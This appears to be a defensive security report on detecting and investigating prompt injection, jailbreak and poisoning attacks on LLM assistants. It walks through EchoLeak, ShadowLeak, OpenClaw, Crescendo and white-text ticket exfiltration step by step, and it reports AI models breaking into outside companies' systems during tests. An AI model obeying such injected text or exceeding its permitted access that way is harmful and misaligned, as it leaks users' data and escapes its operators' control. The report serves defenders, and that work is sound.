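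Attacks on the surrounding server were also a small part of the traffic, but many were plainly hostile. Visitors entered file paths in place of model names, hoping to read cloud credentials and login keys. Others tried to make the server contact internal addresses or to plant cryptocurrency-mining code. In 27 requests, they tried to write a demand for Bitcoin into a model's instructions. In another 501, they tried to download models with their refusals removed, presumably to run them at the owner's expense. A classifier that scores users' prompts would have missed most of these attacks, because the attackers used the server's management functions.

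Raw request counts are a poor guide to the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single honeypot, more than a fifth of all the traffic. Some requests came from legitimate research scanners that map the internet.

The researchers found behaviour that matched 14 of the 16 ATLAS tactics, all except Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement, which the honeypot's design gave attackers little opportunity to attempt. The count makes the activity sound more alarming than it was, because simply using the open server counts as both Initial Access and AI Model Access. The labels also describe only attempts, since there was no model to compromise. One of the 14, "AI Attack Adaptation", appears to be the tactic that the July 2026 data file calls "AI Attack Staging", which is another reason to record the ATLAS version beside a label.

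Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, which is unsurprising because their decoy had no mailbox, documents or staff, so attackers had nowhere to plant a hostile instruction for someone else's assistant to read. The study therefore can't measure how often attackers write instructions into support tickets. The study is more useful to a company that runs its own model server. If that server suddenly produces hundreds of alerts, the analyst should first check whether it is open to the internet, because a firewall change may stop most of them.

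### The top risk that incident counts leave out

In August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit that ranks software risks, published a new *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. Prompt injection is first, as in the previous edition. For the first time, the ranking also uses recorded incidents. ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes still determine three quarters of the ranking and incidents one quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

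Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a defence effect, in which teams fight injection hard, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Misinformation, meaning false output that people or software act on, showed the opposite pattern. It ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, and finished seventh.

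Defences probably explain part of the low count, since companies do buy filters and a blocked attempt rarely leads to a public report. But they are unlikely to be the main reason, because researchers still break into well-defended products. In 2025 and early 2026, researchers published working attacks on assistants from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Salesforce, all of which have large security teams. The explanation also fits poorly with sensitive information disclosure, which is second on OWASP's list. Companies work hard to prevent data leaks too, yet the votes for that risk match the incident record.

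A simpler explanation is that successful injections are rare. A criminal with a stolen password can log in and read the tickets without having to get a model to send them. The success rate of about 2% in the public competitions also suggests that most injections fail.

Successful attacks may also go unnoticed or be recorded in the wrong category. When an assistant hijacked by prompt injection emails ten tickets to a stranger, it does so with an account and a tool it is allowed to use. The company may notice only the data leak and record it as information disclosure. Vulnerability databases add a further bias because they mainly list flaws in products that many customers use, so an attack on one router company's own assistant has no obvious place in them.

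The incident data can't show which of these explanations is right. The databases would contain few injections even if attacks were common and defences poor, so the low count is weak evidence that defences are working, and equally weak evidence that the risk is small. To settle the question, companies that run assistants would have to publish how many injections they detected, how many they blocked, and how many led to a tool request. Until then, neither prompt injection's first place in OWASP's list nor the low incident count helps an analyst estimate whether an alert is real.

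### Seven stages, and none past five

A kill chain lists the stages of an attack, from first entry to final goal. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) define one for attacks on LLM applications. They argue that "prompt injection" has become too vague a name for attacks that persist, spread and receive commands, and propose "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware. They applied the chain to 36 published studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column of the table shows how many of those cases include each stage.

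| Stage | Example in the support assistant | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access (prompt injection) | A ticket brings hostile text into the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation (jailbreaking) | The text gets the model to ignore its rule against revealing customers' data | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model work out which tools and data it can use | 1 |
| Persistence | The assistant saves the instruction in its memory | 17 |
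| Command and control | The saved instruction makes it fetch new orders from a website | 2 |
| Lateral movement | It emails the hostile text to another company's assistant | 11 |
| Actions on objective | It sends customers' tickets to the attacker | 36 |

Attackers can skip or combine stages. The order also differs from an ordinary intrusion, where attackers usually study the target before entering. Here they can use the hostile text to study the target from inside, so they don't need to know in advance which application will read it. Command and control depends on persistence, because an assistant that doesn't retain the instruction after one conversation can't keep fetching new commands from the attacker.

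Injection and jailbreaking are separate steps in this scheme. If a customer tells an assistant that the refund limit no longer applies, the injection step is complete once the assistant reads the message, even if the assistant then refuses.

No case reached more than five stages. The paper lists 22 cases that reached four or more, although its abstract gives at least 21 and its introduction at least 15. The share of cases reaching at least four stages rose mostly between 2023 and 2024, though Brodt and colleagues describe a steady increase. None of the three cases from 2023 got that far, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and January 2026. The share that reached five stages hardly changed after 2024, going from three of 12 to six of 21.

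The stage counts also depend on broad definitions. A hostile email counts as persistence if it stays in a mailbox until an assistant retrieves it, although every email stays in a mailbox until somebody deletes it. Under a stricter definition, several attacks counted as having four stages would have three.

Nearly all the cases are researchers' demonstrations. The clearest exception is the Freysa case of November 2024, in which somebody persuaded an AI agent to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The attack took three stages, but even Freysa was a public game that invited such attempts. The collection therefore shows how far skilled researchers can take an attack on a real product, but not how far criminals usually get, because researchers choose impressive targets and seldom publish failed attempts.

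Whether an attack stays inside the AI application affects how easily a SOC can detect it. In two demonstrations, against Anthropic's Claude and the coding agent Devin, prompt injection led the agent to install ordinary malware, which handled later communication with the attacker. Security software on the machine has a fair chance of detecting such malware. In the two cases in the command-and-control row, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot fetched the attacker's new instructions as text, so there was no malware for security software to detect.

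### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. Aim Security discovered it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in May. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public information.

The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like a request to a colleague. It asks the recipient to compile confidential project files "for compliance" and not to mention the email in the answer. Microsoft had a classifier for injected instructions, but the ordinary business wording got past it. Later, the employee asks Copilot about a project. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and treats the email's text as instructions.

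Copilot then writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes the confidential data. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary links from answers, but it missed a format that places the address at the end of the text. The employee's browser automatically tries to load the image. A security policy allowed images only from approved sites, so the researchers sent the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service that could fetch outside addresses. The data appears in the attacker's server log, and the employee sees at most a broken image.

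Reddy and Gujral map these steps to OWASP's categories and to US government security controls. The ATLAS labels below largely follow those MITRE gives a similar attack on ChatGPT. There are no victim's logs to check, so the last two columns are inferences from how the attack works.

| Step | ATLAS label | Where to find a trace | Would a typical product alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Mail server log, and the mailbox itself | Unlikely, as the email contains no malware |
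| Its wording gets past the classifier | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) is the nearest match | Microsoft's classifier records, if it keeps them | No |
| Copilot follows the instruction | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Copilot's conversation history | Unlikely |
| It collects confidential data | Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) | Records of the files Copilot used, under the employee's name | Unlikely, as the employee may read those files |
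| The browser sends the data out | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | Web proxy log, as a request to Microsoft Teams | Unlikely, as the site is approved |

The exfiltration label differs from the one for the ticket with the white text because the assistant in that attack used its email tool. Here, Copilot only wrote an answer, and the browser sent the data out. An analyst who checked Copilot's tool requests, usually a good habit, would find nothing odd about the step that leaked the data.

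The web proxy, which passes staff traffic to the internet, offers the best chance of finding the attack afterwards. If the proxy decrypts web traffic, its log should contain the full address, including the attacker's site and the stolen data. An analyst who knew about EchoLeak could search for requests to the Teams service that contained an unfamiliar outside address. If the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, the log shows only a connection to Teams, one of thousands that a company makes every day.

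Other assistants leave even less evidence. ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, used hidden instructions in an email to make the agent search a Gmail inbox and send what it found in a request to the attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from the AI provider's servers, so the victim's browser and the company's own monitoring might not record it. The company would have to ask the provider for the evidence.

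Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it targeted a real product, but it has no known victims. Microsoft reported no known exploitation. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* goes further and says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service, so it could search for the attack much better than its customers could, and they largely have to rely on its account.

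Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both classified the attack as needing no user interaction, even though nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question. By that standard, asking the support assistant to summarize the day's tickets wouldn't count as user interaction either, so the flaw behind the white-text ticket could be rated critical on Microsoft's scale for AI vulnerabilities, one level above the earlier estimate.

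### OpenClaw and the criminals around it

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. It can run commands, send messages and finish tasks without asking for approval at each step. In its *OpenClaw Investigation*, MITRE (2026) describes four attacks from January and February 2026, all by researchers, and maps them to ATLAS.

In the first attack, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, much like the exposed Ollama servers. He could read passwords and keys for connected services in the agent's configuration file. He could also use the chat window to make the agent run commands with full control of its container, the isolated environment it ran in. The second attack hid a hostile prompt in a "skill", an add-on that users download from a public registry. The researchers exploited flaws in the registry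 to push the skill's download count above 4,000 within an hour, so the count was not evidence that users trusted it.

The third attack needed only one click on a link. Within milliseconds, it switched off the agent's requests for user confirmation, broke out of the container and ran commands on the computer itself. An analyst can't intervene in an attack that fast and can only respond to the signs it leaves behind. The changed confirmation setting would be one of the clearest.

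The fourth, by the security company HiddenLayer, is the best to follow through the logs because it begins as a prompt injection and ends much like an ordinary intrusion. The table uses techniques from MITRE's investigation. The judgements about logs and alerts assume the agent runs on a company laptop with ordinary security software.

| Step | ATLAS label | Where to find a trace | Would a typical product alert? |
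|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a hostile web page | Drive-by Compromise | Web proxy log | Only if the site is already known to be hostile |
| Text on the page imitates the agent's internal control markers, and the model obeys it | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | The agent's own conversation log | Only if a prompt classifier checks what the agent reads |
| The agent runs a script | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Record of programs run on the laptop | Possibly, depending on the script |
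| The script adds instructions to the agent's future system prompts | AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) or Modify AI Agent Configuration | Record of file changes | Unlikely, if the agent often edits its own files |
| The agent collects new commands from the attacker's server | Command and Control (tactic) | Web proxy log | Possibly, if the connections are regular or the server is known |

Ordinary security software is more likely to detect this attack than EchoLeak, because the agent runs programs and changes files on a machine that the company monitors. But the alert would probably be for a suspicious script, with no reference to an AI agent. If an analyst removed the script and closed the case, the planted instructions would remain, and the agent would go back to the attacker's server for more. To find the cause, the analyst would need the agent's conversation log, and an employee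 who installed OpenClaw without telling anybody may not have kept one.

MITRE suggests that defenders prioritize the techniques that appear most often across the four attacks, including prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to an agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes these as chokepoints that adversaries rely on. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the four attacks were demonstrations of the weaknesses researchers found first in a new product, and criminals may prefer others.

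Trellix, a security company, reports that criminals have used OpenClaw's skill registry to spread NovaStealer, a piece of malware. They tell the user that something is broken, then persuade him to fix it by pasting in a command or installing a fake companion tool. The attack deceives the user and need not involve the model. The pasted command and the malware should leave the usual traces on the laptop, and a SOC can label them with ATT&CK as usual. Trellix also lists hostile instructions in emails and documents among the methods currently used against OpenClaw. The tampered skills in MITRE's investigation and those in the criminal campaign are quite different attacks, so a detection rule written for one could easily miss the other.

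### Intrusions by models under test

Some intrusions in 2026 had no attacker in the usual sense. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express (2026) in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. A victim's SOC would see ordinary ATT&CK techniques in its logs and would be right to treat the alerts as true positives. The frameworks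 fit less well when the analyst asks who did it and why, because all 16 of ATLAS's tactic descriptions begin with "The adversary". Here the testers meant no harm to the companies, and the model was carrying out a task it had been given. The analyst still has to contain the intrusion first, because a stolen password or a malicious package is just as dangerous whoever is responsible. After that, the analyst could ask the AI company what the model did and which systems it reached.

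## Investigating and responding to a jailbreak or prompt injection alert

A company that runs its own assistant can look up what the model did, provided it kept the right records before the alert arrived, whereas a company whose network is broken into by another company's model has to ask that company.

### The published guidance

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is among the most detailed guides to investigating these alerts. Its sample playbooks list steps for people or software to follow in order. In the prompt injection playbook, software scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack wording. It suspends the session if a user typed the wording, filters the document if the assistant retrieved it, and disables the agent if the wording was in its configuration. The software alerts the SOC only after it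 has taken one of these actions.

That order suits a fast attack, but no step checks whether the model followed the attacker's instructions. The analyst learns that the software has suspended a session, but not whether ten tickets had already gone out. The framework covers this in a separate list of questions for forensic investigators, such as whether the attacker got past any guardrails and whether the output included sensitive information. A company that automates the playbook should add those questions to it.

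OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) is for security staff without a background in generative AI and supplements a company's existing response process. In January 2025, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, released a playbook on how organisations can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities (CISA, 2025). It is therefore more useful after an investigation than during one.

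There is little evidence on how well any of this advice works. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists playbooks validated in real operations among the field's needs. Interviews with SOC staff have not provided that evidence either. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on about 25 interviews with practitioners, totaling almost 33 hours and recorded between January 2025 and April 2026, but they covered how SOCs use language models in their own work rather than how they investigate attacks on a company's assistants.

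### Records to keep before the first alert

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the time, the identity of the user or program, the prompt, the answer, the model version, the documents retrieved, the tools used and a session identifier that links them. Developers should also keep old versions of the system prompt, because an answer that breaks the current rules may have been acceptable when the model gave it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that AI incidents involving agents need a different kind of report because they span several steps and components.

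Many companies don't make the text of conversations easy to reach. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced a playbook for investigating its Copilot and Azure AI services. Investigators first establish who used which service and when, then check which files or other resources the AI accessed, and only then look at the alerts. According to TechInformed, the audit logs used for this do not store the full text of prompts and answers. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft did this deliberately, for privacy and security, and that the log also omits the subject lines and text of emails. To read the conversation, an investigator needs a separate tool, such as Microsoft Purview eDiscovery, and permission to use it.

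Metadata alone can give an analyst a strong lead in a prompt injection case, for example by showing that Copilot opened a salary file while summarising a news article. It is nearly useless for a jailbreak that only produces text, because the harm is in the answer, which metadata does not include.

Storing conversations raises a real privacy concern, because customers tell a support chat where they live and when they will be away. The router company could store only the conversations that its classifier flags, but it would then have no record of the attacks the classifier missed. A better compromise would be to keep every conversation for a limited time and let analysts open one only for a named case. If the time limit is too short, however, the company could lose evidence of attacks it discovers late. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a company that discovers someone has been exploiting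 its assistant through prompt injection for three weeks. If that company deleted conversations after 14 days, it could not reconstruct the first week. Microsoft advises companies to settle the conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident.

### A jailbreak alert, step by step

Defender raises a medium-severity alert for a jailbreak that Prompt Shields detected but did not block. The prompt evidence is one sentence in which a customer asks the assistant to have a novel's hero explain how he gets into his neighbour's router.

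The analyst uses the session identifier to recover the full conversation. The sentence is the customer's seventh message. The first six set up the plot, and none would look hostile alone. singhabhi describes this method, called Crescendo, in which the attacker gradually steers a conversation towards something the model would refuse if asked directly. A classifier that scores each message separately may flag three of the seven, which gives the analyst three alerts for one attack. Grouping alerts by session usually combines them, because the method works only if the model can see the earlier messages. If an attacker tries a new story in each chat, the analyst has to group by account or internet address instead.

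She then checks who wrote the text. Seven messages that respond to the assistant's answers almost certainly came from the customer. It would be less certain that the customer wrote a single long prompt that arrived as soon as the chat opened. Microsoft has found many links on public websites that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, and anyone who clicks one may appear in the log as the prompt's author. If the support chat accepts such links, the analyst should find out which page the customer came from.

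Next she reads the assistant's answer to the seventh message. In it, the hero tries the default password, and the assistant declines to go further. The assistant has partly complied, but the company prints that password in its public help articles, so the answer contains nothing the customer couldn't find on the company's website.

If nobody had stored the assistant's answer, she couldn't determine whether it had refused by sending the seven messages again, because its answers vary. If the attack works one time in five, five replays would all end in refusals about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and she would need 14 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Even a success would prove only that the attack can work. A fair test needs the same model version, system prompt and retrieved documents. It should also run on a copy of the assistant with the email tool disconnected,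 or it could leak real tickets.

The tool log for the session contains two searches of the help articles. The assistant fetched no tickets and sent no email.

The analyst now looks for the same text in other conversations. With malware, she could search for the file's hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for every identical copy. Hashes hardly help with prompts, because changing "hero" to "heroine" changes the hash but leaves the attack intact. Blocking the customer's internet address also does little, because other people can use the same story. OWASP therefore treats prompts themselves as indicators of compromise, and expects analysts to study their phrasing and content. Krawczyk and colleagues discuss ways to measure how similar new material is to stored indicators. A similarity search would find the "heroine" version, but also messages from customers locked out of their own routers,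 so somebody has to read the results.

If the search finds nine more conversations with the same plot, all from two accounts on one afternoon, they may come from the company's own testers. The analyst should check the accounts, times and wording with whoever runs the tests. She shouldn't treat a prompt's mention of an authorised test as proof, because attackers make the same claim to get around a model's rules.

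Curious employees are harder to classify. Someone who read about the trick online and tried it to see whether it worked had no permission, but probably meant no harm. Heavy use doesn't identify him either. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's playbook lists more than 50 Copilot events by one user in an hour as worth checking, but Microsoft warns there that power users, automated workflows and testing can look the same. The analyst should examine the outcome as carefully as she would for a stranger, since a curious employee can leak the same tickets. If nothing leaked, his manager can deal with the unauthorized test.

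The customer has no connection to the testers and stopped after the seventh message. The re-rating scheme described earlier would rate a successful jailbreak of this assistant high. But the tool log shows that the assistant read no tickets, so the analyst re-rates the alert as low and closes it as a real attack that did no harm. She sends the conversation to the product team, who may want the assistant to decline such stories sooner.

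### An indirect injection alert, step by step

The second alert comes from the ticket with the white text. It has the same title and severity as the first, and it shows the name of the employee who asked for a summary of the day's tickets.

If the company logs only what users type, the analyst will find a routine request and may close the alert as a false positive. She needs everything the model received, including the tickets that the software added. One of those tickets contains the malicious instruction, which is invisible in the normal view, so she opens the ticket as plain text.

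This step can be quicker in Microsoft 365 Copilot because Microsoft uses separate flags for attacks that a user typed and attacks that came from a malicious SharePoint file. For the latter, the record includes a reference to the file. The analyst still has to read the text, since each flag is only a classifier's verdict.

Sometimes the source is harder to trace. Microsoft (2026) describes a finance analyst who opens an emailed link to a news article and asks an AI tool to summarise it. The link contains instructions after a # sign to make the summary highly negative. Browsers don't send that part of a link to the website, so the site's log doesn't record it, but the tool copies the whole link into its prompt. An investigator would have to find the original email or the tool's full prompt.

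Like the finance analyst, the employee in the ticket case did nothing unsafe. Suspending her account would interrupt her work and leave the hostile ticket in place for the next colleague who asks for a summary. The evidence is in her favour, because the hostile line is in the ticket rather than her message, and she asks for the same summary every morning. This is not conclusive, since a dishonest employee could file a hostile ticket and then ask for the summary. The security analyst therefore checks who submitted the ticket and finds it came through the public form from an address with no link to any employee.

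Then she checks whether the assistant complied. Twenty seconds after reading the ticket, it called the email tool to send a message to an outside address, and the mail server accepted the message. A summary doesn't require sending email, so an innocent explanation is unlikely. If the assistant hadn't called the email tool, she would still need to check the summary for links and images, which can also carry data out, as in EchoLeak.

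The tool log shows that the assistant fetched ten tickets. The analyst lists the customers involved and what each ticket revealed about them, because the company's lawyers need this to decide whom to notify. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that reporting rules vary by country and industry, and many set strict deadlines.

Related attacks are easier to find than they were with the jailbreak, because the attacker needed an email address to receive the tickets. The analyst searches all tickets and outgoing mail for that address. The attacker can open a new mailbox in minutes, so she also searches for white text on a white background. She lists every session in which the assistant read the ticket, including those that raised no alert, and checks whether the assistant saved anything to memory, which would need its own clean-up. After she removes customers' details, the company can share the attack's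 wording and the address with others through a process like CISA's.

The leak is now confirmed, so she raises the alert to high and declares an incident. The table lists the evidence that should change the rating of each kind of alert.

| | Jailbreak | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | The answer contains usable harmful instructions, tool requests follow the prompt, or several accounts send similar text | The assistant makes a tool request that the user's task did not need, its answer contains a link or image that sends data to an unknown site, or other tickets contain the same text |
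| Lower | The original answer was a refusal, and no tool requests followed | The answer is normal and there are no unexpected tool requests, but the text is still in the ticket |
| Close | The prompt was harmless, a test leader confirms the account, time and wording, or the analyst has checked the outcome and dealt with any harm | The text was harmless, such as a customer quoting a scam email, or the team has removed it, checked every session that read it and dealt with any harm |

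An analyst should never lower an alert's severity or close it because a record is missing. If the tool log has no entries for a session, the assistant may have made no tool requests, or logging may have stopped. To tell which, the analyst can check whether the log contains requests from other sessions at the same time.

### When the action itself looks normal

The email was easy to judge because the employee had asked only for a summary. If she had asked the assistant to answer the day's tickets, she would have expected it to send emails to outside addresses.

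MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has studied this problem in ordinary intrusions. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) defines an ambiguous technique as an ATT&CK technique whose observable traces are not enough to show whether the intent was malicious. Looking up a computer's network settings is one example, since administrators and intruders both do it. An assistant's use of its email tool is ambiguous in the same way.

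Feffer and colleagues propose three kinds of context for judging intent. Peripheral context comes from outside the organisation, such as a warning that criminals are targeting router companies. Chain-level context consists of other techniques that occur before, after or alongside the ambiguous one. Microsoft's playbook uses this kind when it links an alert about credentials in a model's answer to someone listing access keys within the hour. Technique-level context covers the action itself:

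- Who: the assistant's own mail account, during a support employee's session.
- What: one message containing ten customers' tickets.
- When: 20 seconds after the assistant read a new ticket.
- Where: a private mailbox that the company had never written to before.

The strongest evidence here is what the assistant did, because it has good reasons to write to strangers but none to send one person ten customers' tickets. A detection rule could look for sessions in which the assistant fetches several customers' tickets and then emails them to a single outside address. Feffer and colleagues call this direct correlation, because the second action depends on the first. They also describe loose correlation, in which several weak signs involve the same user or machine. It suits cases where the defender has only a general idea of what the attacker will do.

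Such rules depend on having the right logs. In the next phase of the research, Cunningham and Feffer (*Context to Confidence*, 2026) looked for the minimum telemetry for a technique, the smallest set of log sources and fields that still supports good detection. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Minimum Telemetry Requirements* gives the method in six steps. A team defines the technique, including its harmless uses, and researches how people carry it out. It identifies the activity that separates attackers from everyone else and finds the logs that record it. It drops any log that doesn't improve detection, and tests the remaining set with a simulated attack.

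The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Telemetry Confidence Scoring* compares sources by adding up their scores on six metrics, with cost as an optional seventh. Fidelity, which measures how detailed the records are, is scored out of 4, and the others out of 5. Coverage is the share of known ways of carrying out the technique that a source can record, and robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid leaving the trace. MITRE designed the method for ATT&CK techniques. The illustrative scores below apply it to the support assistant emailing customers' tickets to an attacker.

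| Metric | Prompt classifier alerts | Assistant's tool log | Mail server log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Noise (higher is quieter) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Timeliness | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Context | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Coverage | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 23 | 22 |

The classifier raised the alert but has the lowest score, mainly because an attacker can avoid it by rewording the prompt. The one-point gap between the tool log and the mail server log means little, since every score is a judgement. The company needs both logs because the tool log ties the email to a session and to particular tickets, while the mail server log shows the true recipients even if a tampered tool has added one. The minimum fields are therefore the session identifier, ticket numbers, recipients and time.

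These totals rank log sources for one purpose, and the same mail server log would be useless for investigating the customer with the novel. The totals also don't give the probability that a particular alert is an attack. Seven companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Citigroup, took part in the research and tested the scoring method. How much it helps in practice is still unknown, and Cunningham and Feffer ask other teams to try it and report how their false positives and workload change.

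### Containment and its costs

Microsoft advises responders to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel, while the Coalition for Secure AI advises them to make forensic copies before containment. Analysts can largely follow both by starting with steps that destroy no evidence, such as holding the assistant's outgoing email, and copying the ticket before deleting it. The coalition's containment steps for assistants with memory include purging the conversation history, which would erase the record that investigators need most.

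| Response | What it stops | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| End the session or suspend the user | More attempts from that account | It may lock out a victim, and an attacker can open another account |
| Revoke the assistant's access tokens | All use of the systems those tokens open | Every user loses those functions until someone issues new tokens |
| Remove the document or ticket | Further injections from that source | Copies may remain elsewhere, and deletion can destroy evidence |
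| Cut tool permissions, or require approval | The harmful action, however the attacker words the prompt | Staff have to send or approve emails by hand |
| Tighten the filter | Known wording and close variants | More harmless messages trigger it, and most alerts may already be false |
| Take the feature down | Every attack through that feature | Customers lose the service, and staff must answer every ticket |

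Microsoft notes that standard SOC runbooks lack steps such as revoking the credentials of an agent's own account, so analysts improvise them each time. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends blocking the agent's outgoing connections and freezing its queues. If the assistant has 15 emails queued when the analyst revokes its access to the tickets, the mail system may still send those emails.

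For the white-text ticket, the company should hold the assistant's outgoing email for approval, copy the ticket and then remove it. The company would have good reason to take the assistant down if it couldn't hold the emails, or if new hostile tickets were arriving faster than staff could find them. It needs none of these measures for the customer with the novel, though ending his session would do little harm if he kept trying.

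An analyst may be too slow to stop an attack. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends having at least one containment action that the team can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause. That is a sensible minimum for people, but the assistant sent the tickets in 20 seconds. *AIR* (2026) instead builds detection, containment and recovery into the agent's own operation. This could stop the email before it is sent, but a false alarm would also interrupt legitimate work with nobody to notice.

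### Why no patch closes the hole

After an ordinary break-in, developers can often find the faulty code, fix it and repeat the attack to confirm the fix. They can do the same for some prompt injection routes. The summarising tool can discard everything after the # sign, and the ticket system can strip out white text. But the attacker can write the same instruction in black at the end of a long ticket, and it may still work because the model receives instructions and data as one text.

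Blocking the attacker's exact wording helps for a few hours. Microsoft calls lists of blocked inputs necessary for triage but a losing proposition as a permanent solution, because attackers adapt. It divides the response into three stages. In the first hour, the team blocks known inputs and restricts access. Over the next 24 hours, it extends these measures to related attacks. The first two stages give the team time for the third, which takes longer and involves changing classifiers, models and the wider system.

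Proving that a fix works is also difficult. If the attack fails 300 times out of 300 against the repaired assistant, the company can be about 95% confident that the attack's success rate is below 1%. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who filed 100 such tickets would still expect one to work. The result also applies only to the wording the company tested. Microsoft therefore recommends testing under varied conditions and monitoring for a period after each stage. MITRE's Secure AI project may help with the testing. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the project has developed scripted prompt injection attacks on company chatbots and plans to release the code.

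The most durable repair is to limit what a successful injection can do. The company could give the summary feature no email tool. When the assistant answers a ticket, the company could let it write only to the customer who filed it and read only that customer's tickets. The limit on reading is necessary because the attacker filed a ticket too and could otherwise have other customers' tickets sent to him as a reply. With these limits, an injection could still make a reply rude or wrong, but it could not leak ten tickets.

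### Who decides

Switching off the email tool stops the leak, but it also stops replies to all waiting customers. The SOC can judge the attack, while the product team knows what the feature is worth to the company. In an example table of responsibilities from the Coalition for Secure AI, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, AI engineers carry it out, and legal staff advise. In a separate table, product managers are accountable for defining the severity and priority of playbooks, although the SOC does the work. According to Microsoft, the commander doesn't need the most technical expertise, but everyone must know who has the authority.

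Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation from Google's trust and safety team, separates cybersecurity incidents, which affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. Under that division, the SOC would handle the leaked tickets, and the product or trust and safety team would handle the story about the router. The distinction is useful once someone has investigated, but both alerts arrived with the same title and severity, so the SOC has to start the investigation of each.

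The company should decide in advance who can take which steps, so that an analyst who finds a leak at night doesn't have to wait until morning for permission to stop it. Analysts should be able to act without approval if the step affects only one session or tool and can be reversed within minutes, such as ending a chat or holding emails. The product owner should decide whether to take the whole assistant down. If the owner doesn't respond within an agreed time, the incident commander should decide.

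Neither team can retrain a model that another company hosts, but they can change their own prompts, filters, documents and tools, and report the attack to the provider. Contracts should specify what the provider will log, how quickly it will hand over the records, and whom the SOC can call at night.

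## Investigating and responding to suspected poisoning

The ticket with the white text took effect within 20 seconds, and the logs of one session recorded both the cause and the damage. A poisoned document, memory or model, however, can cause harm months after the attacker's last action, when the company may have deleted the relevant logs. The attacker may also have acted at a supplier, whose logs the company never had. If the attacker planted a backdoor in the model, ordinary tests won't reveal it unless they happen to include the trigger.

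An analyst usually starts from a symptom, such as a phishing link in an answer or a customer's complaint about a wrong bank account number. The symptom doesn't show what the attacker poisoned, or even that there was an attacker.

### Poisoned documents

The document store usually has the best evidence, because its version history shows who changed an article, when, and what the article said before. If the assistant's log also lists the passages it retrieved for the wrong answer, the analyst can find the false account number directly.

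Without that list, she can work backwards from the wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, a tool that needs the customer's question, the wrong answer and access to all the documents. It retrieves the five passages closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one pushes towards the wrong answer. It sets aside any that do and retrieves again until it has five that don't. In tests with three attacks on three document collections, its accuracy was at least 97.4%, and it wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of harmless passages.

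An attacker can make a poisoned document harder to trace by disguising its connection to the wrong answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) report in *Who Taught the Lie?* that RAGForensics fails when this happens. Their tool, RAGOrigin, also measures how closely each passage matches the question and how strongly it steers the model towards the wrong answer. They tested it against 15 attacks on seven collections, the largest with 16.7 million texts, and it consistently found the poisoned passages.

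Both studies focus on wrong answers caused by attacks. If an employee mistypes the account number, RAGForensics should also flag the article, because it traces an answer to its source without checking whether the text is true. The analyst needs the version history, and perhaps a conversation with the employee, to tell a typing error from an attack.

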